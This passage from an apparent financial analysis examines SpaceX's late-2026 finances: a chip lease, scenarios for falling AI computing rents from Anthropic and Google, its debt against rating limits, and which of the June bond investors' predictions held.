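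If SpaceX's savings kept falling at the fourth quarter's pace, they would reach its target minimum of $25 billion by the summer of 2027. The chip lease postpones that date, because investors will pay for 85% of the new chips when they arrive. This is probably why SpaceX accepted a rate above 8% while it still had $90 billion in the bank. It could have bought all $51.3 billion of the equipment outright, but would then have had much less left for Starship, satellites and new data centres.

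### What happens if computing rents fall

The next table starts from SpaceX's operating profit in the third quarter and changes only the rent from Anthropic and Google, which comes to $26 billion a year at full price. It keeps SpaceX's costs the same, because chips lose value whether or not anyone rents them.

| $ billion a year | Operating profit or loss | Interest on both borrowings | Left over |
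|---|---|---|---|
| Third-quarter pace | 11.2 | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| With Google's rent added | 22.2 | 4.8 | 17.4 |
| Both customers pay half | 9.2 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| Both leave and the chips stand idle | −3.8 | 4.8 | −8.6 |

SpaceX could still pay its interest if both rents halved. But the table's figures are optimistic because they exclude the Vera Rubin chips. Spread over five years, the cost of those chips would lower operating profit by about $10 billion a year, and the chips would also need power and buildings. If rents halved because the world had too many chips, the new ones might earn little, and the $4.4 billion left over would become a loss of almost $6 billion.

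Such a loss would not force SpaceX to default. Connectivity's operating profit of $2.37 billion a quarter, or $9.5 billion a year, would cover the interest on both borrowings twice. It would not cover the $14.0 billion needed for interest and repayments together. But if SpaceX stopped building data centres and the AI business at least paid its own running costs, $65 billion of savings could make up the difference for more than a decade. If SpaceX kept building in the hope that rents would recover, it could use up those savings in less than a year. The main risk to lenders is therefore that Musk would react too slowly to a fall in rents.

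### Ratings and further borrowing

SpaceX still had its investment-grade ratings in early December. Moadel reported that Fitch left its BBB+ rating unchanged after the October lease announcement, and neither Moody's nor S&P is known to have changed its rating since June. Johnsen told investors he was confident SpaceX would stay investment grade.

The lease leaves less room for earnings to fall short. Adding its $43.6 billion to September's debt gives $81.6 billion. Once all the chips arrive, the company would need yearly EBITDA of at least $33 billion to keep its debt within Fitch's limit of 2.5 times EBITDA, compared with $15 billion in June, when its debt was $38.4 billion. Third-quarter cash flow suggests that the company can reach $33 billion if the large tenants stay.

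SpaceX is likely to borrow again. Johnsen said the company was discussing "a number of available pools of debt capital", and analysts expect its debt to reach $350 billion in 2029, according to figures Melissa Otto of S&P Global gave Gerut. The same analysts expect capital expenditure of $197 billion in 2028. Annual interest on $350 billion of debt would be $20.5 billion at the average rate on the June bonds, or $29 billion at the rate on the chip lease.

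Other uses for the money are appearing. In October, SpaceX agreed to buy radio licences from the investment firm Grain Management for a reported $8 billion. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the third quarter also mentions "the evaluation of a potential combination with Tesla", but warns that the talks might not continue or lead to a deal.

### Which June predictions held

The investors who liked the bonds were right about how soon the AI business would earn money. John Lloyd of Janus Henderson had predicted that much of the near-term spending would pay off quickly, and AI revenue rose more than ninefold between the first quarter and the third, though part of the increase came from Cursor. Moody's had expected the business to reach a turning point, and it seems to have done so within months. Michael Campion's objection to lending against expected income is weaker now that much of that income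 has arrived.

Starlink also did about as well as the rating agencies had hoped. Connectivity's revenue was 69% higher than a year earlier. But it added 1.6 million consumer subscribers in the quarter, fewer than the almost 2.3 million analysts had predicted.

The sceptics were right about the borrowing and the price. Mark Dowding of RBC BlueBay had warned that SpaceX might issue much more debt, and within six months of the sale the company had more than doubled what it owed, including the new lease. Michael Leshock's estimate that SpaceX could burn $28 billion in 2026 was too low. It burned about $19 billion in the first and third quarters combined, and its spending plans imply more than $20 billion for the fourth. Those who thought a spread of 1.1 to 1.75 points was too low could point to the 2.90 points that investors received in November on debt backed by chips.

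An expert quoted in The Business Times' *‘A lot of leeway’* (2026) had called SpaceX's business "unusually strong and unusually hard to model". Analysts forecast third-quarter AI revenue of $6.5 billion, $1.1 billion less than SpaceX reported, even though the quarter had ended three weeks before the results came out. The agencies' ratings depend on similar forecasts for 2028.

Lloyd's hope of an upgrade has not yet come true, and S&P did not expect the cash burn to end until about 2030. Fitch assumed that SpaceX would slow its building programme to protect its rating, but this has not been tested because lenders have so far given it the money to build faster. If the talks with Tesla lead to a deal, that will test James Dow's warning about Musk's control sooner, since the bond contract gives the June lenders no vote on it.
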